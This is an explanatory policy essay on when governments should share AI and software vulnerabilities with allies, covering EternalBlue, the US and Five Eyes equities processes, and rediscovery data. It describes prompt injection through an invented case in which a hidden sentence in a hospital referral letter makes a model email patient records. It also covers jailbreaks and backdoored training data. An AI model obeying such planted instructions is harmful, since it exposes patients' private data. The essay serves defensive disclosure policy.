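# Sharing AI Vulnerabilities with Allies When Adversaries May Exploit Them First

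## What is shared when an AI flaw is shared, and who might misuse it

Anyone who finds a serious flaw in an AI model has to decide whom to tell before a fix exists. Makers and users of ordinary software have faced the same decision for decades. It is harder when a government finds the flaw, because it has allies to protect and adversaries who would want to exploit it.

In an invented case, an AI model sorts referral letters for hospitals in five allied countries. Testers from one of the five governments discover that a sentence hidden in a letter can make the model email patient records to a stranger. If they told only the developer, the fewest people would know about the flaw, but every hospital would be exposed until the developer acted. They could also tell the other four governments, whose hospitals could stop using the model on incoming letters that same afternoon. If they published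 the flaw, every hospital and every hostile intelligence service would learn of it at the same time.

### The basic terms

The hidden-sentence problem is a model flaw, a weakness in an AI model or its safeguards that lets someone make the model behave in ways its developer meant to prevent. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system of reporting such flaws, defines "flaw" more widely to include bad behaviour with no attacker behind it. It uses "incident" only for an event that has already caused harm or broken a policy. A software flaw is a weakness in ordinary program code. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a flaw to do something unauthorised; in the hospital case, it is the doctored letter. A mitigation is a fix or partial defence, such as a software patch or a classifier (a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs).

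CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find software flaws work with the software's makers, lists three competing meanings of "zero-day" in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*: a flaw that neither the maker nor the public knows of (the sense used in the US government's own policy), one that becomes public before the maker hears of it, and one that becomes public before a fix exists. For questions of sharing, it is most useful to define a zero-day broadly, as a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed.

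An embargo is a period in which those who know of a flaw agree to keep it secret. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* recommends an embargo of a few days to a few months, with a definite end date and the smallest group that can deal with the problem. The agreement is informal and relies on good faith, with no legal force. Any participant may leave at any time, and the main consequence is that the others may exclude that participant from the next case. Governments can add secrecy laws to this basic arrangement.

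### Kinds of model flaw

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out a vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. Four kinds of weakness matter most for decisions about sharing.

- A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model answers a request it ought to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.
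- Prompt injection exploits the fact that a model receives its operator's instructions and untrusted text together. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a referral letter, and the model follows them.
- Poisoned training data lets an attacker shape a model before anyone uses it. In the backdoor version, the model does what the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern.
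- Weaknesses in the systems that hold a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, let a thief copy it. The thief can then train away its refusals. The hole in the storage system is often an ordinary software flaw, but patching it does not bring the copy back.

Who can use a warning depends largely on the kind of flaw. A hospital can respond to a prompt injection by disconnecting its model from outside letters. It can do very little about a jailbreak that helps a stranger plan a crime, because the stranger is using the model and only the developer can change how it answers. If training data is poisoned, other developers who used it need to know. Some jailbreaks also work on many companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so a report to one developer probably won't reach the others.

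Software flaws found by an AI system differ from flaws in AI models, though news coverage can easily blur the two. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, almost always without human help, and it restricted the model to selected partners. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of such systems and of a decade of public records, found that the number of disclosed software flaws more than doubled in 2026. Software flaws are weaknesses in ordinary code that makers can usually patch, whereas developers often struggle to remove a model flaw cleanly. But whoever finds either kind faces the same choice about whom to tell, and some organizations, including CERT/CC, take reports of both.

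### Five levels of detail

A finder also chooses how much to tell, from a bare notice that something is wrong to a file that anyone could use in an attack. The hospital case gives an example of each level.

| Level of detail | What the hospital warning would contain | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | "We have reported a flaw in this model to its developer" | Time to prepare for a fix | A hint about where to look |
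| How severe it is | "It can expose patient records" | A reason to put this problem first | A reason to put this target first |
| How to defend against it | "Stop the model from sending email while it reads outside letters" | Protection, even without understanding the flaw | A strong clue to the flaw |
| How it works | "The model obeys hidden text in letters" | A way to check the fix and look for similar flaws | The discovery itself, with an exploit still to build |
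| A working example | The doctored letter | A direct test of its own systems | An attack that is ready or nearly ready |

Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has been trying out the lowest level in public. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes only the maker, the product and the relevant dates. Willis (2025) announced the trial and explained that companies that build on someone else's product often integrate fixes late, and that an early notice gives them something to watch for. He called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws reported to Apple days earlier.

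Willis's case rests on the point that everyone already assumes complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from news of one more. That seems right for a notice as vague as "a flaw in macOS". It is less convincing for a notice that a named model's safeguards against bioweapons requests have failed, since an attacker would learn that a search will succeed. CERT/CC has also warned that announcing a problem without a remedy can give the adversary an advantage until a remedy is available.

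Disclosing too little about a flaw also has drawbacks. Installing a fix takes effort, and CERT/CC observes in *Public Awareness* that defenders often put it off unless someone gives them a good reason. Far fewer install a fix when the maker never mentions the flaw behind it. Yet the fix itself can reveal the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019), in its published answers on disclosure policy, reports that attackers study patches and quickly work out the full details, even when the maker and the finder try to withhold them. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers has some advantage here, because it can add a classifier without giving anyone code to take apart, although an attacker can still probe what the classifier blocks.

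Most of the disagreement is about the two highest levels. Project Zero publishes technical descriptions and sample attack code, usually after a fix is out, and holds that this helps attackers less than people expect. Its reports typically cover one link in a chain of flaws, so an attacker still has a lot of work to do, and anyone skilled enough to do it could usually have found another way in. This argument assumes that writing exploits is slow and takes skill, which AI is starting to change. According to *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), language models can already write sample exploits for certain classes of catalogued software flaw, though the work is expensive and some models refuse. So far, Lbath and colleagues have found no noticeable change in the recorded time from disclosure to attack.

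Project Zero's argument barely applies to jailbreaks and prompt injections. The working example is often a piece of text that anyone can paste, and a precise description of how it works is nearly enough to reproduce it. Developers still have good reason to want working attacks, since they need them to test their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, reported in its *Progress Update* of February 2026 that members had exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks under a confidential agreement.

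### Marking how far information may travel

Security teams have a separate convention for saying who may receive a warning, whatever its level of detail. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that the sender puts on a message. The current version comes from FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents, and FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* text sets these limits:

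- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. In a meeting, that means the people present.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows sharing inside the recipient's own organisation, with those who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER adds the organisation's clients, again only where they need to know.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a wider community, but never through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

Senders may add restrictions of their own, and a recipient who wants to go beyond the label must get the sender's explicit permission.

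In the hospital case, an allied cyber agency could forward the warning to hospitals that count as its clients if it were marked TLP:AMBER, but not if it were marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Even under the stricter label, the agency could tell hospitals to take the model off incoming letters without saying why. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, notes that a recipient may use restricted information to protect outside organisations without giving them the document. CISA also tells government staff who forward an AMBER warning to partner agencies to re-mark it AMBER+STRICT, so that it goes no further.

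TLP labels have no legal force and set no rules for encryption or storage, so they only guide recipients who want to cooperate. They offer no protection against an intruder who is already reading a recipient's email, which is probably the case that should worry a government most. The defaults can also surprise people. Under CISA's guidance, listeners should treat an unlabeled spoken remark as TLP:CLEAR, and a TLP:GREEN message that names no community may go to cyber defenders in general.

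### Earlier defence against more chances of a leak

CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* describes the extremes of telling everyone everything at once and never telling anyone anything. It cites earlier Carnegie Mellon research that found neither is best for society. Between these extremes, each additional recipient can start defending itself sooner, but is also one more place from which details of the flaw can leak.

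The second effect builds up as more parties are told. CERT/CC, in *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, supposes that each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking during a case. With 10 parties, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99%. With 100 parties it is about 90%, and with 1,000 it is about 37%. In 2021, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge range of products. At the same supposed rate, the chance that nobody leaked would have been about 19%.

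The 1 in 1,000 figure is illustrative rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that all parties are equally careful and independent of one another. Counting an allied government as "one party" is a poor fit because many people inside it may handle a warning. Leaks can also happen without disloyalty. CERT/CC points out that some participants have other priorities and tell people earlier than the finder would like. It considers a shorter embargo a more reliable protection than a shorter list of recipients.

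The adversary may, however, already have the flaw, in which case secrecy leaves defenders uninformed and denies the adversary nothing. How often this happens is the central question, and the evidence is thin. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people independently find about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1.4% over a typical 90-day embargo, which would suggest that short embargoes are fairly safe. But the estimate covers software flaws rather than AI flaws, and it may not hold now that AI systems search the same code at scale. In 2026, severe flaws that had been in widely used code for a decade or more were discovered several times more often than before. Google Project Zero cannot tell when an attacker already knew of a flaw it reported, but believes this happens regularly enough to justify firm deadlines. A jailbreak that requires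 only patience and a keyboard may well be rediscovered sooner than a software flaw.

The risk also depends on which adversary gets the information. Criminals who wait for ready-made attacks gain most from publication, especially if it includes a working example. A capable intelligence service could often find the flaw itself, so a leak mainly saves it time and lets it exploit the flaw for a while if the defenders do not notice. The ally receiving the warning could also misuse it, since its intelligence agency may see a chance to exploit the same flaw that its hospitals need to fix.

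Project Zero tells the maker and, by default, turns down affected organisations that ask for an early copy. In its experience, sharing under embargo has led to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who is told. CERT/CC is more willing to tell operators of important services early, provided they can put a defence in place before the fix arrives. The allied hospitals would qualify in the case of the hidden sentence, because they can disconnect the model from their post. CERT/CC also accepts that some flaws are dangerous enough to hold back indefinitely, until few vulnerable systems remain, but only while there is no evidence that an adversary knows of them or that anyone is using them.

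## The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the EternalBlue leak

A government that learns of a software flaw can keep it secret and use it to break into the computers of hostile governments, terrorists or criminals, an option that CERT/CC and Google Project Zero would not consider. But most of the world runs the same few operating systems, browsers and phones, so the flaw usually also exists in the government's own hospitals and those of its allies.

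The US settles such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), a government procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence or military use. The "equities" are the different agencies' interests in the decision.

### How a flaw goes through the process

The current rules are in a public charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). Agencies must submit any flaw that is new and not publicly known. Poor configuration and the misuse of a device's existing features do not count. The charter's phrase "information systems and technologies" is probably broad enough to cover an AI model, but an agency could still argue that a jailbreak, which an attacker types into the ordinary text box, only misuses an existing feature.

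A submission goes through these steps:

1. The agency describes the flaw and the affected products to the process's secretariat, and recommends disclosing or withholding. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, runs the secretariat.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies.
3. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies concerned try to reach a consensus.
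4. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and votes if its members cannot agree.
5. An agency that loses the vote can contest the result through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.
6. If the answer is to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the answer is to withhold, the board looks at the flaw again every year until the government discloses it or it becomes public or harmless.

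The board has members from the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, and from the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA and Cyber Command take part under Defense, and the FBI under Justice.

Members weigh four groups of considerations:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether users would install a fix.
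- Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: how valuable the flaw is against important targets, and whether other methods would work as well.
- Commerce: what would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
- International partnerships: what would happen to relations with other countries if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

The item on international partnerships covers only the diplomatic damage to the United States if others discover that it knew about a flaw. No group is devoted to the danger to an ally's hospitals while the flaw stays open.

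The board also has options between full disclosure and silence. It can give certain organisations a defence without revealing the flaw, restrict how US agencies use the flaw, inform the maker indirectly, or tell American and allied government bodies at a classified level. A classified warning would let an ally protect its ministries but would do much less for a family doctor's surgery, where nobody has the clearance to read it.

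The process exempts flaws from the board's review if agencies buy them under a non-disclosure agreement or receive them from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, according to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day. Agencies must still report these flaws to the board's chair, and each agency must tell the other members how many it has kept out of review.

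### From a secret policy to a public charter

The process grew out of a classified cybersecurity directive that President George W. Bush signed in 2008. Officials worked out a procedure over the next two years, and it took effect in 2010. The U.S. government (2015) released a censored copy of the policy after a lawsuit. The policy covered flaws that foreign allies had disclosed to the US, and told agencies to classify them appropriately before they entered the process. The markings on the paragraph about these flaws allowed officials to share it with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

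The public learned of the process in 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and had exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and, to support the denial, revealed that the government had a formal process "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws. The office did not mention that agencies had failed to follow the process between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that only the NSA had reviewed flaws in those years, and had done so internally.

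The Trump administration published the current charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about hoarded exploits after the government lost control of classified hacking tools. The new version put the National Security Council in charge and made disclosure the default unless the government has an overriding interest in using the flaw.

A law passed in 2019 requires yearly figures on the process. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is a single page and seems to be the only edition the public has seen. The government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 had first come up in earlier years. The number that vendors later patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

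### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to Schneier on Security's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, which draws on Washington Post reporting, the NSA used it for more than five years and worried about what would happen if somebody else obtained it, as later happened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2012, or earlier | The NSA is using EternalBlue |
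| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers starts leaking NSA hacking tools |
| By early 2017 | The NSA, having learned of the theft, warns Microsoft |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for the versions of Windows that it still supports |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, a self-spreading program that uses EternalBlue, locks computers and demands a ransom |
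| 13 May 2017 | Microsoft releases emergency patches for older versions |

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Microsoft's *Analysis of the Shadow Brokers release* (2017) dates the burst of attention from security researchers to the April release. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry. If they were right, a hostile state with a modest budget got a first-rate American exploit for free.

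WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The best account of the harm to any one ally is the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into the attack's effects on Britain's National Health Service. The NHS was not a specific target, but the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England. It locked 34 of them out of their devices, and the other 46 had other problems, such as losing email after shutting it down as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

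The health service counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. Nobody recorded how many family doctors' appointments or ambulance journeys the attack affected, and the Department of Health did not know what the disruption had cost. The damage could have been worse, but on the first evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in WannaCry that stopped it from locking more machines.

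Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws. Fortune (2017) quoted him comparing the situation to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". In comments published in International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, former Pentagon cybersecurity official Mike McNerney defended the NSA, pointing out that it had identified the risk and told Microsoft, which then issued a patch.

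McNerney has a point, because the patch had been available for 59 days before the attack. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which the March patch covered. But NHS Digital could not make trusts act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its advice. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected cybersecurity at 88 trusts, and none had passed. The National Audit Office reports that better management of internet-facing firewalls would also have protected the infected organisations, whether or not they had installed the patch.

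So an early warning to this ally would have achieved little unless someone acted on it. The warning's content may also have mattered. International Business Times faults the NSA for not making clear to the public how dangerous the flaw was. The trusts had a patch and an instruction to install it, but the news that thieves already had a working NSA exploit for the flaw would have been a much stronger reason to interrupt a hospital's work. By then the US would have lost little by telling allied governments this, and it is not publicly known whether it did.

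Disclosure in 2012 would probably have prevented most of the damage. Microsoft was still supporting Windows XP then, so a patch would have reached even the oldest machines in the hospitals. Everyone else would have had five years to install it instead of two months. But the NSA would have lost five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

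The NSA lost EternalBlue through theft, but the equities debate has mostly concerned rediscovery, which happens when someone else independently finds the same flaw. If an adversary is likely to find a flaw soon anyway, withholding it leaves a country's own people exposed in return for a brief advantage.

The estimate of 5.7% a year that Lbath and colleagues cite comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart (2017) for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. For each exploit, three analysts worked out when BUSBY had found the flaw, then searched public databases, mailing lists and other sources for signs that an outsider had since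 disclosed it.

Outsiders found and disclosed only 0.87% of the stock over a typical 90 days, but 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. No feature of a flaw, such as its type or the platform it affected, reliably predicted whether it would last.

A newly found flaw was less safe than the 5.7% annual figure suggests. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about 18 months, or a loss of roughly 17% a year at a steady rate. The two figures probably differ because a stockpile contains many flaws that have already survived for years, while Ablon and Bogart found that rediscovery, where it happened, often came within the first year. A review board mostly considers new flaws, so 17% is probably the better guide for it.

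In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public evidence of serious flaws reported to the makers of four pieces of software, and counted how many were reported by at least two independent finders.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android phone system | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
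| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes soon after the first version came out. Some of Chrome's apparent duplicates were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's own automatic testing tool. A manual check lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Herr and colleagues also suggested in the first version's abstract that rediscovery of secret US-held flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped the calculation behind that claim from the revised paper because so little is known about what the NSA holds.

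The two studies differ mainly because they covered different people looking for different flaws. BUSBY's developers chose flaws that would make good exploits, while the public reports cover a much wider range, including some that are hard to exploit. About 60% of the BUSBY exploits were for closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, whereas Herr and colleagues studied open-source code, which anyone can read. Software makers also pay rewards for reports, which encourages many people to search the same places.

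The timing differs too. Herr and colleagues could count only second finders who reported the flaw between the first report and the public fix, since hardly anybody reports a flaw that already has a patch. Their count therefore misses some rediscoveries when a flaw is fixed quickly. It also misses some because records are incomplete. For example, two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

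The public reports may be more useful evidence for setting an embargo, because they concern flaws that a maker knew about and had not yet fixed. Someone else reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws within three months of the first report. Both figures are far above RAND's 0.87%, and they suggest that a 90-day embargo is riskier than the 5.7% yearly estimate implies. Most of the second finders presumably wanted the flaws fixed, though, and nobody knows how closely hostile hackers follow the same pattern.

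The main gap in both studies is that a hostile intelligence service has no reason to report a flaw it finds, so its discovery would appear in neither dataset unless somebody caught the service using it. Ablon and Bogart could not get data on an adversary's stock to compare with BUSBY's, so they used public discoveries as a stand-in, which they call "a weak assumption". They write that the true overlap could be higher, because government teams look for similar flaws with similar methods, or lower, because such teams tend to stop once they have a few good exploits for a given target. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* likewise points out that the rate at which secret flaws become public is not quite what critics of the process most want to know.

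The Shadow Brokers' leak provides a little direct evidence. Herr and colleagues note that one of five serious flaws in the leaked NSA tools had already appeared in someone else's attacks. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this rate because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stock leaked.

Even a low yearly chance of rediscovery adds up when an agency keeps a flaw for as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue. At 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within five years is about 25%. At Herr and colleagues' 12.7% a year, it would be about 49%, although their data cannot show that this rate holds year after year. Neither figure includes the added risk of theft.

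### Criticisms and official replies

Officials argue that the US cannot disclose every flaw because exploits produce intelligence, help identify attackers and provide evidence against criminals. The White House gave these reasons in a statement that accompanied the charter (reproduced in Sauter, 2017, *Document*). Few critics dispute that governments will keep some flaws secret. They mostly object to who decides, what escapes review and how little outsiders can check.

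The exemption for agreements is perhaps the hardest part to defend on security grounds. Zero Day explains that a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the flaws that skip review include those that other buyers are most likely to have. RAND's data are consistent with this, since exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

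The exemption for foreign partners has a better justification, because an ally would be reluctant to share a flaw if an American board could vote to disclose it. But the exemption also means that two allied governments can know of a flaw in their hospitals' computers without the board ever discussing it. Unless the ally has its own review process, nobody may weigh the hospitals' interests.

Critics also object to the NSA's influence. The agency runs the secretariat, is one of the main users of exploits, and was the only agency reviewing flaws for the first few years. The 2017 charter partly addresses this complaint by putting the National Security Council in charge and naming the civilian departments on the board, but it is hard to say how much this limits the NSA's influence. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 figures, told Zero Day that the public cannot see how often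 "offensive agencies" outvote defensive ones, or how many decisions are unanimous.

Officials have often replied that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that held in fiscal 2023, the 39 disclosures would imply that the board withheld no more than about four. But the government has not published how many it reviewed or withheld that year, and the 90% excludes exempt flaws and those kept from earlier years. The ten older flaws in the 2023 figures show that agencies keep some for at least a year. Nobody has explained why the board later decided to disclose them. If it did so because it learned that others were exploiting them, that would be valuable evidence on rediscovery.

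Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the board can measure the risks it is supposed to weigh. Even Microsoft struggles to track where its code is used, because other companies build it into medical devices and banking machines. The board presumably knows even less about the computers of an allied health service. Since the intelligence agencies do not record which disclosed flaws software makers patched, the board can learn little from its past decisions.

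The process is also easy to change. Only the reporting requirement is in law, so a president can rewrite the rest after notifying the congressional intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, told Zero Day in early 2025 that he could imagine the second Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep flaws unless they have a reason to disclose them.

### What AI discovery changes

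AI systems that search code weaken the case for withholding flaws, because they make it less likely that a flaw will stay secret. Long-lived flaws are probably the most affected. A quarter of BUSBY's exploits lasted more than 9.5 years, and flaws like those were the most valuable for an agency to withhold. They tend to sit deep in widely used code that people had supposedly already checked, which is where discoveries of old flaws surged in 2026.

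AI may also make searchers' methods more alike. One explanation Ablon and Bogart give for the low overlap in their data is that private exploit developers and public bug hunters used different techniques and so found different flaws. Herr and colleagues add that when a search tool is widely available, malicious groups are more likely to be using it too. If the NSA, a foreign intelligence service and Microsoft all run similar models over the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, perhaps at about the same time, soon after a better model comes out.

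Nobody appears to have repeated RAND's measurement since AI systems began finding flaws in large numbers, so the size of the change is a guess. If the yearly rate tripled from 5.7% to 17.1%, the chance that nobody else finds a given flaw within five years would fall from about 75% to 39%.

More rediscovery can improve security. If Microsoft finds a flaw the NSA has kept secret, the NSA loses an exploit and everyone else gets a patch. Rediscovery is dangerous when a hostile intelligence service finds the flaw first, or when hospitals are slow to install the patch, as they were in 2017. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether software makers and their security partners get the strongest models before adversaries do.

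Supporters of withholding could reply that AI lets an agency find new flaws as fast as it loses old ones. That seems right, but it also means the agency loses less by disclosing a flaw, because it can soon find another. A stronger reply is Ablon and Bogart's argument that if software contains a great many flaws, fixing one protects people only modestly, because an attacker can usually find another. This is more persuasive for an obscure flaw than for one like EternalBlue, which could spread an attack between computers around the world without anyone clicking on anything.

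The yearly review also looks too slow, because it suits a world in which most secret flaws stay secret for years. If several groups can search the same code every time a new model appears, an adversary may well have been using a flaw for most of the year before the board reconsiders it.

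## The Five Eyes: rules for sharing secrets, and exploits sold to a Russian broker

The American review board decides only what the US government does with a flaw. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand use much of the same software, and their agencies have their own rules about which flaws to disclose, keep secret or pass to one another. Together with the United States they make up the Five Eyes, probably the closest intelligence partnership in the world. They should be better placed than any other group of governments to share news of a dangerous flaw quickly and still keep control of it.

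### The UKUSA agreement

Britain and the United States signed a secret agreement on communications intelligence in 1946, which they later renamed the UKUSA agreement. The other three Five Eyes countries joined through later arrangements. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, released the early texts in June 2010, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

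The 1946 text lists six kinds of work whose products the two sides exchange:

- intercepted traffic
- documents and equipment that either side has acquired
- traffic analysis, which means studying the pattern of messages without reading them
- codebreaking
- decryption and translation
- information about foreign communications organisations, including their procedures and equipment

By default, the exchange is "unrestricted on all work undertaken." One side can exclude something only if it asks and the other agrees, and both commit to keeping such exceptions to a minimum. So an agency can't withhold anything under the agreement without letting its partner know.

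A software flaw fits this list awkwardly. A weakness in a foreign army's radios would clearly count as information about its equipment, but nobody drafting an agreement in 1946 had reason to consider a weakness in a product also used by hospitals in Britain and America. The later texts that outsiders have seen are old too. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* describes appendices from 1959 to 1961, which the campaign group obtained by suing. It is therefore hard to say whether the partners' current rules mention software flaws, or how they treat them.

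### Originator control and tearlines

A country can share secrets more freely with a partner that cannot pass them on. Under originator control, the agency that supplied a secret decides who else may receive it. A version of this between countries is called the third-party rule, and Privacy International found it in a 1961 security agreement between Britain and the United States. The group calls the rule an obstacle to oversight. An agency may not be free to show its own country's watchdog the material a partner has shared.

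The UK government has published a modern example in its rules for sharing bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information about individuals. An overseas agency that receives one must not pass it outside its own organisation without explicit British agreement. British officials also consider whether to restrict copying and storage, and whether to require the recipient to destroy the data when it no longer has grounds to keep it. These rules cover personal data, but an agency would presumably protect a flaw it wants to keep secret at least as strictly.

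The drawback is that this can delay warnings. An Australian official who learns from GCHQ that a product is dangerous may know which hospitals use it but still have to ask the agency before telling them.

Intelligence agencies reduce this problem with tearlines. A tearline report has a full version for readers with the right clearance and a second version for a wider audience, with the sources and methods removed. The name comes from the line on a paper report where the reader could tear off the part that was safe to pass on. The recipient can forward that part within the limits marked on it, without asking for further permission.

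Writing a tearline about a flaw is harder than writing one about, say, a planned bombing. With a bombing, the writer mainly has to hide how the agency learned of the plot, but with a flaw, the writer also has to avoid teaching readers how to carry out the attack. In practice, the writer will usually explain how to defend against the attack and leave out the reason for those steps.

### The British, Canadian and Australian equities processes

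Before an agency shares a vulnerability with allies, it has to decide whether to tell the product's maker. Three of America's partners, Britain, Australia and Canada, have published their procedures for making that decision. Britain published its procedure in November 2018 and Australia followed in 2019, according to *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Gaudion, 2021). Australia's is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Responsible release principles*. Canada's is in *CSE's Equities Management Framework*, from the Communications Security Establishment, the Canadian equivalent of the NSA. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* gives a good account of the British process. It comes from IPCO, the independent office that oversees how British agencies use their surveillance powers.

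| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Disclosure is in the national interest | No stated default | Disclose |
| Who decides | A technical panel, then a board whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | A technical panel, then a board with one chair from the defensive side and one from the spying side | A group of technical experts, then a board of senior managers |
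| Whose safety counts | Britain and its allies | Canada and Canadians | Australia and Australians |
| Flaws that a partner has shared | Reportedly exempt | Reviewed, with the partner's own assessment as one factor | Not mentioned in the principles |
| Review of withheld flaws | Within 12 months | At least every 12 months | "On-going", with no fixed period |
| Independent oversight | IPCO | A review agency and a committee of parliamentarians | The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security |

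New Zealand does not appear to have published an equities process. The *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* from its NCSC covers only flaws that outsiders report, not those that the country's spies find themselves. The centre describes itself as a conduit that tries to pass reported flaws to the maker.

All three published processes leave the decision with officials who belong to, or work closely with, the agency that would exploit the flaw. In Britain, the final say in most cases belongs to the head of the NCSC, the defensive arm of GCHQ. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* contrasts this with the American arrangement, in which the NSA runs the secretariat, and suggests that Britain may give more weight to harm at home, but notes that the head of the NCSC was a director of GCHQ. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from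 global community* reports that Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended this link. He argued that if the centre were independent, the spies would still look for flaws and the defenders would be less likely to hear of them.

Levy's argument is reasonable, though it makes outside oversight more important. IPCO observed one meeting of the British board in 2019 and planned to observe at least one more the following year. IPCO's *The Equities Process* explains that this oversight began at GCHQ's request and that regulations gave it a legal basis in December 2022. Australia's written rules go further, because they require a yearly report to its Inspector-General covering every decision. None of the three routinely publishes the numbers.

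The closest thing to a British figure comes from Robert Hannigan, who ran GCHQ until 2017. He told The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that Britain and the United States both released more than 90% of the flaws they found. He said an agency that withheld nothing would have "basically no tools to do the job". He would argue for withholding a flaw only if nobody less sophisticated than the main Western governments was likely to find it and keeping it secret would not affect wider public safety.

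Hannigan's percentage has the same weakness as the American one. If the withheld tenth includes the flaws in the most widely used products, a high disclosure rate can still leave a great deal of danger. AI discovery of vulnerabilities has probably also made his first condition harder to meet since 2017.

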